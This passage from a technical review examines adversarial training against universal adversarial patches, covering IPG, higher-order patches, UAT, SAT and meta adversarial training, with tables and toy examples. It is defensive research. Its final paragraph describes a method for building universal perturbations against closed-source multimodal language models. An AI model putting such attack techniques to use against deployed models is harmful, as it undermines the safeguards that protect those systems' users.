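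Their final test shows the same dependence from the attacker's side. They used Brown and colleagues' method to optimise one set of patches against the original classifier and another against the defended one. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

| Classifier and patch size | Undefended | Defended, patches made for the original | Defended, patches made for the defended model |
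|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 10% of image | 4.1% | 64.2% | 41.0% |
| VGG-19, 25% | 0.6% | 49.5% | 14.7% |
| Inception-v3, 10% | 6.8% | 68.4% | 51.3% |
| Inception-v3, 25% | 1.4% | 54.1% | 23.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 10% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 60.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, 25% | 2.3% | 64.2% | 35.0% |

Neither set of patches appeared in training, so memorisation can't explain the difference between the last two columns. That difference, a loss of 14 to 35 percentage points for the defender, comes from the weights that the attacker optimised against. Still, 41% is a large improvement on 4%, which suggests that the defence learned something more general than a reaction to particular patches.

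However, the test patches targeted the same ten classes that the generator had imitated in training, while an attacker could choose among 1,000. Gittings and colleagues also photographed a printed patch on or near objects of 47 classes. The undefended classifier assigned the patch's target class to 84 of 126 photographs, and the defended one to only 5. But both classifiers were given the same patch, so it cannot have been optimised for each of them.

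### Incremental patch generation

In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) went back to a fixed stock and tried to make it more varied. They argue that ordinary optimisation keeps producing similar patches, which leaves a model trained on them vulnerable to different ones. Their method, incremental patch generation, optimises a patch on a random sample of a few hundred images for 200 epochs and saves the result. It then draws another sample and continues from the saved patch, so a single run produces a series of patches much faster than separate runs would.

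The incremental patches were almost as strong as one optimised on the much larger full set of available images. Their average attack success rate (roughly the share of objects that the detector misses) against the object detector YOLOv5 was 0.600, compared with 0.669 for the full-set patch. Lee and colleagues also found that the detector's internal responses to the incremental patches were more spread out than its responses to patches made by the usual method. They took this as evidence that the incremental patches covered more of the detector's weaknesses.

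For training, they pasted 50 such patches into images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects, and left half of the training data clean. The detector's mAP on clean images barely changed, from 0.470 to 0.468. They then tested the detector on the training patches, on random noise, and on new patches optimised against the trained detector in the same way as the originals.

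| Attack success rate | Random noise | Patches used in training | New patches against the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.525 | 0.621 | – |
| Trained detector | 0.178 | 0.162 | 0.588 |

After training, attack success fell by 0.459 with the training patches. With new patches it fell by only 0.033, from 0.621 to 0.588, about 7% as much. The detector had overfitted to the training patches. Someone who tested only those patches would have concluded that training had solved most of the problem, but an attacker with access to the new weights could still do nearly as much damage as before.

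The patches covered about a quarter of the image or more, and random noise alone made the original detector miss about half of the objects. Optimising the patch added only about 10 points. After training, noise did far less harm, but newly optimised patches did 41 points more harm than noise. The detector apparently learned to cope with having part of the image covered, but not with an attacker who adapts to it.

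Lee and colleagues take the results as evidence that the training significantly improves the detector's "inherent robustness". That may be fair for random noise, but a 3-point improvement against new patches is hard to describe that way. The 50 patches may well have been varied, but the method had fitted them all to the original detector, so they would not necessarily cover the patches that work once training has changed its weights.

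The trained detector also did better on images with the known patches (mAP 0.755) than on clean images (0.468), which is odd because a patch hides part of the scene. Lee and colleagues don't explain the difference. The detector may have learned to use the patches as clues to where objects are, much as the toy model did, or the patched test images may have overlapped with the training images. In either case, the figures for known patches probably exaggerate the benefit of training.

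Classifiers that detect whether an image contains an adversarial patch are a different kind of defence, but they overfit in a similar way. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained each classifier on a single patch and tested it on that patch and nine others. The best combination for known patches was about 99% accurate. A different combination did best on unfamiliar patches, with an average accuracy of 79.9% for COCO images and 76.9% for ImageNet.

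The nine unfamiliar patches were not optimised against these classifiers, but their different appearance alone lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Incremental patch generation had a harder test, because its new patches were both unfamiliar and optimised against the trained detector.

### Higher-order patches

If one round of training only makes the detector robust to the last attack, more rounds might gradually make new attacks less effective. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* with YOLOv10, a newer detector from the same family. They count rounds by "order". A first-order patch attacks the ordinary detector, and training on that patch gives a first-order detector. A second-order patch attacks the first-order detector, and so on.

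The patches were meant to hide people from the detector. In training, Bayer and colleagues pasted a patch into each person's box with a probability of 25%, because they expected a detector that saw patches too often to start treating them as part of a person. They tested every detector on four patches of each order, which were optimised in the same way as the training patches but never used in training. They measured average precision (AP), which is mAP for a single class. Like Liang and colleagues, they used a plain grey patch as the baseline, so AP loss here means the drop from the AP with a grey patch. Clean AP stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 where they reported it, and AP with grey patches was mostly 0.52.

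The four experiments varied how many new patches each round added and whether training also used the patches from earlier rounds.

| New patches per round | Old patches kept? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Poor against patches of all orders; AP loss of 0.10 on average and up to 0.16 |
| 3 | No | Better against later patches, but weaker against those of the previous round |
| 1 | Yes | Later detectors stayed robust to earlier patches |
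| 3 | Yes | Similar pattern, with higher AP overall |

When each training round used one new patch and none from earlier rounds, average precision (AP) fell from 0.52 to about 0.36 in the worst case. Using three patches per round helped, but the detectors became less robust to earlier patches. For example, the second-order detector did worse against first-order patches than the first-order detector had. Keeping the old patches in training removed this problem.

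It isn't clear why three patches per round worked better than one when the old patches stayed in training. The detectors may have been more robust, or the patches optimised against them may have been weaker. Bayer and colleagues lean towards the second explanation after testing the patches on 21 undefended detectors. But for several orders they report a lower AP on those detectors, which would normally mean the patches were stronger.

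Keeping old patches in training did not stop new ones from working. Higher-order detectors were more robust on average than lower-order ones, but against patches of a still higher order, their performance recovered only part of the way to its level with a grey patch. Later patches also reduced performance more, on average, than first-order ones. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone cannot efficiently protect a detector against such attacks.

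The set-up may have made the training look less effective than it could be. The patches were 75% to 90% as wide as the shorter side of the person's box during training but only 50% as wide in the main test, so the detectors had not trained on patches of that size. Bayer and colleagues warn about such mismatches. They could run only a few rounds because each patch takes hours to optimise. More frequent updates might also have helped, since each detector trained for 100 epochs on a fixed set of patches, even in the experiments that kept every old patch.

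## How can training perturbations keep up with changing weights?

Two methods from late 2018 replace the fixed stock with perturbations that change with every batch of images. Universal adversarial training (UAT), by Shafahi and colleagues, uses one perturbation throughout training and adjusts it after each weight update. Shared adversarial training (SAT), by Mummadi and colleagues, computes new perturbations for every batch, but each one only has to work on a small group of images. Both teams designed their methods for perturbations that cover the whole image.

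### One perturbation for the whole of training

UAT aims directly at the universal risk:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

The condition under the maximum means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Instead of making a new perturbation from scratch after every weight update, which Pérolat and colleagues had rejected as infeasible, Shafahi and colleagues take a single gradient step. For each batch, UAT works as follows:

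1. Add the current perturbation to every image in the batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and take an ordinary descent step.
3. Using the new weights and the same images, compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the perturbation.
4. Move every pixel value of the perturbation by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
5. Clip the result to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ and keep it for the next batch.

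Shafahi and colleagues' method is essentially stochastic PGD with a weight update before each step. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 80,000 steps with batches of 128 images, so they also updated the perturbation 80,000 times. The method relies on each weight update being small. A perturbation that was very effective before the update should still be very effective afterwards, and one more gradient step may be enough to adjust it to the new weights.

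Image-specific perturbations provide some direct evidence that a perturbation can stay effective as the weights change. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) saved a model after each epoch of adversarial training and tested perturbations made for the three previous versions on the current one. The perturbations kept most of their strength, scoring above 0.93 on a scale where 1 means equal damage to the current version and the one they were made for. Reusing perturbations across epochs also made them stronger. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step per epoch over ten epochs produced as high a loss as 12 steps from a fresh start.

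Zheng and colleagues point out that the weights change drastically early in training, which soon makes old perturbations useless, so they reset their perturbations from time to time. UAT should have less of this problem because it updates its perturbation after every batch. An image-specific perturbation is updated only when its image comes up again, an epoch later. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, that is about 390 weight updates.

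### Following one pixel

The step size in UAT equals the perturbation bound, so each pixel of the perturbation can take very few values. With $\varepsilon=8$ and a start at zero, the only possible values are −8, 0 and 8.

A toy model shows how such a pixel follows a changing weight. The correct label's score includes the pixel's value times the weight, so moving the pixel in the direction opposite to the weight's sign lowers that score. Each training update moves the weight by 0.1 in the direction of the pixel's sign, or leaves it unchanged if the pixel is zero. The weight starts at +0.15 and the pixel at 0.

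| Batch | Weight after its step | Harmful direction | Pixel's move | Pixel after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.15 | down | 0 → −8 | −8 |
| 2 | +0.05 | down | −8 → −16 | −8 |
| 3 | −0.05 | up | −8 → 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.05 | up | 0 → 8 | 8 |
| 5 | +0.05 | down | 8 → 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +0.05 | down | 0 → −8 | −8 |

From here, the pattern of batches 3 to 6 repeats. When the weight changes sign in batch 3, the pixel takes two updates to move from the old worst value to the new one, and in between the model trains on a batch with no attack at this pixel. Training still reduces the most that the pixel can take away from the correct label's score from 1.2 to 0.4, because the weight now stays between −0.05 and +0.05.

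The step is so long that two gradients of the same sign in a row always push a pixel to its limit, wherever it was before. The pixel therefore retains little from earlier batches. Shafahi and colleagues describe the perturbation's updates as accumulating through training, but this is true only in a limited sense.

They also tried two gentler updates, plain gradient steps and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel. To compare the rules, they measured training accuracy just before and after each perturbation update. A larger drop means a stronger adversary. The sign rule produced the largest drop. Plain gradient steps produced no visible drop, and models trained with them were more vulnerable to universal attacks.

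### Both gradients from one backward pass

A network computes its loss in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass. Universal adversarial training (UAT) does both passes twice per batch, once to update the weights and again to update the perturbation after the weights have changed. A variant of UAT needs less computation because it gets both gradients from a single backward pass and updates the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the order of the updates should make little difference, since a universal perturbation hardly depends on which images are in the batch.

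The perturbation's gradient is then slightly out of date, because it was computed for the weights before the update. In the toy model, the pixel keeps moving in the old direction for one batch after the weight has changed sign. The weight therefore swings between −0.15 and +0.15 instead of −0.05 and +0.05, and the pixel can do three times as much harm. The toy model exaggerates the effect because its weight changes sign every few batches. In real networks, the variant was also less robust than the full method, though it took hardly longer than ordinary training.

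Image-specific training can use the same shortcut, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training for Free!* But each image has its own perturbation, which a single backward pass updates only once. Their method therefore repeats each batch several times in a row and reduces the number of epochs by the same factor. It also starts each new batch with the perturbations from the previous one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses this method to train its robust models. UAT doesn't need the repeats, since every batch improves the same perturbation.

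### One perturbation per group

A perturbation for one training step only has to work on the images in that step, whereas a true universal perturbation has to work on new images too. SAT therefore splits each batch into groups, which Mummadi and colleagues call "heaps", and computes one perturbation for each group. The number of images in a group is the sharedness, $s$.

Their best setting for CIFAR-10 had batches of 128 and a sharedness of 64:

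1. Split the 128 images into two groups of 64.
2. Start each group with one random perturbation within the bound $\varepsilon$.
3. Add it to all 64 images and compute the gradient of their average loss, capped as in stochastic PGD.
4. Move every pixel value of the perturbation by $\varepsilon/2$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip it to the bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each perturbation has had four updates.
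6. Take a training step on the perturbed images and discard both perturbations.

The four moves add up to $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel can reach any permitted value from any random start as long as the gradient keeps the same sign. On a subset of ImageNet, Mummadi and colleagues used groups of 32 and five steps of $0.4\varepsilon$, which also add up to $2\varepsilon$.

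The networks had already finished ordinary training before they were fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and perturbed losses. A coefficient between 0 and 1 determined how much the perturbed images counted.

### From image-specific risk to universal risk

The case for larger groups comes from the ordering of the risks. Let $d$ be the batch size and $G_j$ the $j$-th group. The risk for sharedness $s$ is the average loss when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for each group:

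$$\rho^{(s)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{s}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d/s}\;\max_{\xi_j\in\mathcal{S}}\;\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i\in G_j}L(\theta,x_i+\xi_j,y_i)\right]$$

The outer average runs over random batches. With $s=1$, every image has its own perturbation, and the formula gives the image-specific risk $\rho_{adv}$. If the sharedness doubles repeatedly until it reaches the batch size, Mummadi and colleagues obtain the following chain:

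$$\rho_{adv}=\rho^{(1)}\geq\rho^{(2)}\geq\rho^{(4)}\geq\cdots\geq\rho^{(d)}\geq\rho_{uni}$$

This is because, if a group of 64 is split into two groups of 32, the attacker can still use the larger group's perturbation on both halves and do the same damage. Choosing the best perturbation for each half separately therefore does at least as much damage. The last inequality holds for the same reason, since the attacker could use the best universal perturbation on every batch, which gives an average loss of $\rho_{uni}$ over random batches.

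Suppose a batch has four images and three perturbations, P, Q and R, are available. P causes errors on images 1 and 2, Q only on image 3, and R only on image 4.

| Sharedness | Groups | Best perturbations | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | P, P, Q, R | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 / 3 and 4 | P, Q | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | all four together | P | 2 of 4 |

A universal attacker could cause at most two errors on this batch, but image-specific training prepares the model for four. Training with sharedness 4, where four images share one perturbation, removes this excess. The universal risk could be even lower if P causes errors on fewer than half of the images outside this batch.

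Mummadi and colleagues suggest that, with SAT, the model no longer has to learn to resist the weakening of existing features. In a street scene, they observed that an image-specific perturbation both added features of the attacker's target and weakened existing ones, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can't weaken existing edges this way, because the attacker doesn't know where they will be. A perturbation shared by 64 images is similarly limited. The attacker knows all 64 images, but a single pattern can't erase different edges in each of them. SAT therefore mostly trains the model to resist added features, which a universal attacker also has to rely on.

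Larger groups require almost no extra computation. Each attack step runs all 128 images forward and backward through the network, whatever the sharedness. With $s=1$, the method uses the 128 gradients separately, and with $s=64$ it averages them into two, which takes almost no time. The sharedness could be as high as 128, but in preliminary experiments Mummadi and colleagues found little further benefit beyond 64.

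The argument requires nested groups, meaning that each larger group consists of two smaller ones, and an attack that finds a perturbation close to the worst one for each group. The second condition is much harder to meet. PGD can only underestimate a group's true maximum, and a tighter bound is of little use if the estimate is far below it. After four steps, the estimate may even fall below the universal risk.

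### Where each method can fall short

The two methods make nearly opposite compromises, as this comparison for a batch of 128 images shows. The first row gives Mądry and colleagues' settings for image-specific training on CIFAR-10.

| | Perturbations per batch | Starting point | Attack steps per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific training | 128 | random | 7 |
| SAT, sharedness 64 | 2 | random | 4 |
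| UAT | 1 | result from the previous batch | 1 |

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that UAT's perturbation can follow the changing weights closely enough. Metzen and colleagues add that one slowly changing perturbation is neither strong nor varied enough to prepare a model for all the others. They think a model can easily overfit to a single perturbation, even one that keeps changing. Their evidence includes a classifier they trained with UAT, using a patch that started from random pixels. The classifier resisted patches started from random pixels far better than patches started from real images.

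A more recent method in a different field has a similar risk. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) trains with an adversary that persists from batch to batch and takes three steps on each. The paper warns that this adversary might get trapped in a local extremum during training, where small steps no longer make it stronger and the adversarial loss becomes useless. For evaluation, the method therefore starts a new adversary on every batch and gives it more steps.

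The lack of variety also shows up in per-class accuracy. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one universal perturbation, and accuracy fell in every class except "bird". On CIFAR-100, many classes kept a high accuracy. They consider this unsurprising, since universal perturbations tend to contain features of one dominant class. When they computed a separate perturbation for each CIFAR-10 class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in all ten.

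A modified version of universal adversarial training (UAT) keeps one perturbation per class. In each batch, every image receives the perturbation for its correct label, and one backward pass provides the gradients for the weights and all the perturbations. An attacker would need to know the correct label of each new image to do this, but the labels are available in training. The resulting models were more robust to ordinary universal perturbations than models trained with the original UAT. The largest improvements were in classes that had remained vulnerable under the original method, such as birds, cats, deer and dogs.

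This supports the criticism that one perturbation isn't varied enough. But the class-wise attacker is also stronger, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of a stronger attack. By the same reasoning as for groups, the class-wise risk lies between the universal and image-specific risks. The approach may also become less reliable with many classes. In a batch of 128, each perturbation would be updated using about 13 images with ten classes, but only one or two with a hundred.

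SAT's perturbations are more varied, since every batch produces new ones from new random starts. Its weak point, according to Metzen and colleagues, is the assumption that a few gradient steps are enough to turn a random start into a strong perturbation. SAT also discards its perturbations after each batch, along with the information they hold about the model's weaknesses. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is wasteful, at least for image-specific perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues object that repeating the search slows down every weight update and so limits how long training can practically run.

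Indirect evidence suggests that a short search for patches from a random start often fails. Metzen and colleagues could seldom fool classifiers trained with SAT when they started from random pixels, even with 2,500 steps. Other attacks reduced the same classifiers' accuracy to almost zero, so the random starts were missing harmful patches. A five-step search during training would probably miss them too.

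### Adapting the methods to patches

Besides the usual pasting and clipping, patches require a new choice of step size, because UAT and SAT both derive theirs from $\varepsilon$.

In their version of SAT for patches, Metzen and colleagues let all 128 images in a batch share one patch and updated it in five steps of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel could cross the whole range within one batch, as in the original SAT. For UAT, they used a step of 0.01, so a pixel needed at least 100 batches to go from black to white. In the original UAT, a pixel could go from one limit to the other in two batches.

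The patch version was therefore much slower to respond to changes in the weights than Shafahi and colleagues' original method. Metzen and colleagues note that they didn't tune these step sizes extensively. Their criticism that UAT updates its perturbation slowly applies more clearly to their patch version than to the original. A larger step might have helped the patch keep up, but it would also have made fine adjustments harder, and the model would still have trained on only one patch at a time.

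## How does meta adversarial training adapt many patches at once?

Metzen and colleagues designed meta adversarial training (MAT) to combine the strengths of UAT and SAT. Like UAT, MAT carries its patches over from one batch to the next, so it keeps what earlier batches revealed about the model. Like SAT, it gives a patch several gradient steps before the model trains on it. MAT also stores many patches (1,000 in the main experiments), while UAT has only one.

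These stored patches, or meta-patches, are only starting points. For each training image, MAT copies one of them, alters the copy to mislead the model more on that image, and trains the model on the image with the altered copy applied. It then moves the stored patch slightly towards the altered copy. The rule for this update comes from meta-learning, which studies how training on many related tasks can make the next task quicker to learn.

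### Learning a good starting point

One branch of meta-learning looks for a starting point from which a few gradient steps are enough to solve a new task. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, introduced a very simple way to find one, which they called REPTILE. It repeats three steps:

1. Pick a task at random.
2. From the current starting point $\phi$, take $k$ gradient steps on that task, which lead to a new point $\tilde\phi$.
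3. Move the starting point a fraction $\sigma$ of the way there: $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \sigma(\tilde\phi - \phi)$.

An older method, MAML, optimises the starting point directly. It measures the loss after the $k$ steps and calculates how a change in the starting point would have altered it, which requires differentiating through all of those steps. REPTILE skips this calculation. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) says that REPTILE saves time and memory but has a somewhat weaker theoretical foundation.

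Nichol and colleagues illustrate the idea with sine waves. Each task is to predict a whole wave from ten of its points, and the waves differ in height and phase. The waves average to zero over all phases, so a network trained on all the tasks jointly does best by always predicting zero. A network trained with REPTILE also predicts roughly zero at first, but its internal features let it fit a new wave closely after 32 gradient steps on the ten points.

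The number of steps makes the difference. If $k=1$, the average REPTILE update is just a gradient step on the average loss, which is joint training. For larger $k$, Nichol and colleagues derive an approximation for the average move, where $\alpha$ is the size of the inner steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\tilde\phi-\phi}{\alpha}\right]\approx -k\,G+\tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,\alpha\, I$$

$G$ is the gradient of the average loss. $I$ is the direction that increases agreement between gradients from different batches of the same task. When these gradients agree, a step that helps on one batch also helps on the others, so learning is fast. With $k=1$ the second term vanishes, and with $k=5$ it is $10\alpha I$. The approximation holds only when $k\alpha$ is small. According to *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024), it is not clear in general how far REPTILE departs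 from the exact gradient that MAML computes.

REPTILE usually learns starting weights for a network. Metzen and colleagues instead use it to learn starting pixels for a patch, and they train the model's weights in the ordinary way, so the finished model needs no adaptation when someone uses it. Each task is to find a patch that fools the current model on one image. Tasks close together in training are similar because a single training step changes the weights very little.

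The theory doesn't apply exactly to MAT, which uses the same image for all $k$ steps and takes sign steps rather than plain gradient steps. With plain steps on a single image, the two gradients whose agreement $I$ increases would be the same gradient, so $I$ would point in the direction that makes that gradient larger. REPTILE would then favour patches that a few steps can make much more harmful, which are the starting points a defender wants. With sign steps, this argument is only suggestive, so the case for MAT has to rest on experiments.

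### One training step

Each meta-patch $\Xi$ comes with its own target class and its own step size $\alpha$, both of which stay fixed throughout training. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, MAT works as follows:

1. Draw $F$ meta-patches at random, paste each into the image at a random place, and compute the loss on the correct label. Keep the patch and place with the highest loss.
2. Starting from that patch, take $K$ sign steps of size $\alpha$ that make the target class more probable, and clip the pixels to the valid range after each. The image and the place stay the same. Call the refined patch $\xi$.
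3. Paste $\xi$ into the image and take an ordinary training step on the model's weights, using the correct label.
4. Move the stored patch towards the refined one: $\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi+\sigma\,\xi$.

In the Tiny ImageNet experiments, $F=5$, $K=5$ and $\sigma=0.25$. (The printed pseudocode for the first step actually draws $F+1$ patches, one more than the text describes.)

With a batch of 128 images, MAT refines a separate patch for each image, then updates the weights once using all 128 altered images. If several images share the same meta-patch, MAT averages their refined versions and moves the stored patch towards the average. The first step favours patches that currently do a lot of damage, so these get refined more often than they would if all 1,000 patches were equally likely to be chosen, which would be about once every eight batches.

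The target class affects only the refinement. The algorithm doesn't prevent a patch's target from being the image's own class, in which case the refinement would help the model classify the image. But this happens in only about one draw in 200, and choosing the most harmful of several draws should make it rarer.

### A single pixel

Suppose a pixel of a meta-patch has a stored value of 0.40 on the brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the patch's step size is 0.01. Following the gradient's sign, the third of the five steps darkens the pixel and the other four brighten it.

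| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | | up | up | down | up | up |
| Value | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The model trains on the patch with the pixel at 0.43. The new stored value is

$$0.75\times 0.40+0.25\times 0.43=0.4075$$

so only a quarter of the change remains for later images.

The next image to use this patch might push the pixel the other way, with one step up and four down. The refined value would then be 0.3775, and the stored value would return to 0.40. If the two images were in the same batch, the refined values would both start from 0.40 and end at 0.43 and 0.37. These average to 0.40, so the stored value would not change.

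A stored pixel therefore changes much over time only if many images push it in the same direction. Stochastic PGD gets a similar effect by averaging gradients over a batch before each step, whereas MAT averages over successive images while the model's weights are also changing.

### How UAT fits in

MAT becomes UAT when it stores only one patch and uses $K=1$ and $\sigma=1$. The pixel above would then go from 0.40 to 0.41 in a single step, and MAT would store 0.41 unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore treat UAT as a special case of their method. Image-specific adversarial training on patches also fits this scheme if every refinement starts from a fresh random patch.

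| | Stored patches | Starting pixels | Refinement steps $K$ | Share of the change kept, $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-specific training on patches | none | random | 5 | 0 |
| UAT | 1 | random | 1 | 1 |
| MAT | 1,000 | real images | 5 | 0.25 |

MAT's updates differ slightly from those in the original UAT. UAT moves the perturbation one step along the sign of the batch's average gradient. MAT takes a separate step for each image and averages the results, so a pixel can move by less than a full step when the images' steps point in different directions. MAT also refines the patch before updating the weights, while Shafahi and colleagues update the weights first.

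UAT updates both the patch and the weights one gradient step at a time. Metzen and colleagues, citing an analysis by Nichol and colleagues, argue that such joint training misses information in higher derivatives and may learn poor starting points. By that analysis, $K$ separates joint training from meta-learning. $\sigma$ only determines how quickly the stored patch follows.

### Keeping a thousand patches different

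A single meta-patch can easily get stuck near a patch that targets one class. Each class probably has at least one patch that makes the model predict it most strongly, and small steps rarely lead from one such patch to another. Metzen and colleagues therefore suggest storing more patches when there are more classes. They used 1,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and ten for a traffic-light detector with four classes. The 1,000 patches take up little memory. At 24×24 pixels each, they contain about 1.7 million colour values, as many as 140 of the training pictures.

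MAT gives each patch a fixed target class to keep the patches varied, since the same attack tends to exploit the same few weaknesses however many patches are stored. It assigns the classes in turn, so every class of Tiny ImageNet is the target of five patches.

MAT draws the patches' step sizes on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 0.1, so about a third of the patches have step sizes below 0.001, a third between 0.001 and 0.01, and the rest above 0.01. Patches with large steps can explore, while those with small steps make fine adjustments. In five steps, a patch with the largest step size can change a pixel by up to 0.5, and one with the smallest by up to 0.0005. The stored patch keeps a quarter of each change, so turning a black pixel mid-grey takes at least four refinements with the largest step size and at least 4,000 with the smallest.

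With MAT, the defender also doesn't have to tune the step size, because training covers a wide range of values. Metzen and colleagues found that the older training methods were very sensitive to this setting.

Finally, MAT uses data initialisation, as the stronger attacks do, and takes each meta-patch's starting image from its target class. A patch meant to make the model predict "orange" starts as a photograph of an orange. Such an image may already fool the model to some extent, as Metzen and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues in which pieces of texture fooled models even without further optimisation.

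### Which parts matter most

To measure what each part of the method contributes, Metzen and colleagues changed one part at a time and trained five models for each variant. They tested these models on new universal patches, because reusing the meta-patches from training could have given a biased result. They optimised the new patches using stochastic PGD from random pixels, from real images, and with a filter that keeps only low frequencies.

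They also used a "transfer attack", which starts from patches that worked earlier in the same training run. After every epoch, they took the earlier patch that did the most damage to the current model and optimised it further. Every five epochs, they added a patch optimised from random pixels. This attack can reveal a weakness that new attacks no longer find.

The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, averaged over the five models. "Worst" is the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most.

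| Variant | Worst | Transfer | Low-frequency | Real-image start | Random start | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| No targets | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| $\sigma=1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| $F=1$ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| $K=1$ | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Meta-patches started from random pixels | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

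The starting pixels of the training patches matter far more than anything else. When they are random, worst-case accuracy falls from 0.53 to 0.23. Even with 1,000 patches, varied step sizes and a target for every class, training apparently never reached the kind of patch that an attacker finds by starting from a photograph. Accuracy against patches started from random pixels stays at 0.56, so a defender who tested only with random starts would have missed the drop.

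Metzen and colleagues also trained models with CutMix, which pastes unrefined patches from other pictures into the training images, and the worst attack reduced the models' accuracy to 0.02. Real images make good starting points for MAT, but the model has to train on the patches after gradient steps have refined them.

The number of refinement steps comes next, with a loss of 8 points when $K$ falls from five to one. This is limited evidence for meta-learning over joint training, because a single step also makes the training patches weaker, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the quality of the learned starting points.

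Choosing the worst of five patches instead of taking one at random adds 5 points. The gain appears under all four attacks and levels off by $F = 10$. Each draw also has its own random location, so some of the gain may come from training on more harmful locations rather than on better patches.

Targets and a small $\sigma$ each add just 3 points, and this gain depends entirely on the transfer attack. Under the other three attacks, models trained without targets or with $\sigma=1$ did as well as the full method or slightly better, and models trained with $K=1$ were at most 2 points behind. With only five models per variant, chance could also explain part of a 3-point difference.

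An outside attacker couldn't normally run the transfer attack, since it requires versions of the model from earlier in training. But the patches it finds work on the finished model, and another attacker might find them some other way. Robust accuracy under the other attacks therefore makes these variants look more robust than they are. A plausible explanation is that training on a less varied or weaker set of patches removes the weaknesses that are easy to find but leaves some older ones.

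The table has no row for the number of meta-patches, but accuracy under the transfer attack during training was higher with more of them. In the traffic-light experiments, going from ten patches to one, both with $K=1$, lowered the detector's mAP under low-frequency patches from 0.27 to 0.17.

### Universal starts, image-specific patches

MAT is a hybrid of universal and image-specific training. It starts each patch from one learned across many images, then adapts it with five gradient steps on the image it will cover, at the position it will occupy. The model therefore never trains on a truly universal patch, even though MAT aims to make it robust to universal patches.

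Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss is a biased estimate of the universal risk, because a refined patch fits its image too closely and causes a higher loss there than a patch optimised over all images would. They expect the bias to be small because they typically refine for no more than ten steps. Refining and training on the same image also makes the estimate less noisy and reduces computation, and they think these benefits outweigh the bias.

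The step size strongly affects how image-specific a patch becomes. Roughly 30% of the meta-patches have step sizes too small for five steps to change any pixel by 1/255 (about 0.004), the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. These patches remain effectively universal. At the high end of the range, five steps of 0.1 can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white, so little of the original patch may be left if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

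The selection step, which comes before any refinement, is also image-specific. Picking the most damaging stored patch for each image does at least as much damage as using one stored patch on every image. MAT tries only five of its thousand patches on each image, so its training loss includes only part of that extra damage.

The training loss can also underestimate the universal risk. If none of the five draws is close to the most harmful universal patch, a few small steps may not reach it, and the model will train on a weaker attack. MAT's training loss is therefore not a reliable upper or lower bound on the universal risk, and only a separate attack can show how robust the model is.

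The $K=1$ result suggests that some fitting to the individual image does no harm and may well help, since the models with less of it were less robust to universal patches. But this fitting is not enough on its own. Metzen and colleagues also trained models with five steps from random patches instead of stored starting points, and these models had almost no robustness to the same attacks.

### Later uses of the idea

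No independent group appears to have retested MAT with its own attacks, and the existing tests share some features with the training. Both start patches from real images, and the attacks use step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1, the same range as the meta-patches. The attacks do run much longer, for 2,500 steps on changing batches, and the low-frequency filter has no counterpart in training. Still, an attack that differs more from the training might do more damage.

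Attackers have also begun to use learned starting points. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) applies REPTILE to universal perturbations against models that take both images and text. Each target is a task, and the attacker has only a few images to make a perturbation for it. A perturbation that starts from zero tends to work on those images but transfer poorly. The method therefore learns a common starting point from many targets and moves it towards the average of the adapted perturbations, much as MAT does when several images share a patch. An attacker could try the same against a MAT model, and would have the advantage that the model's weights no longer change.

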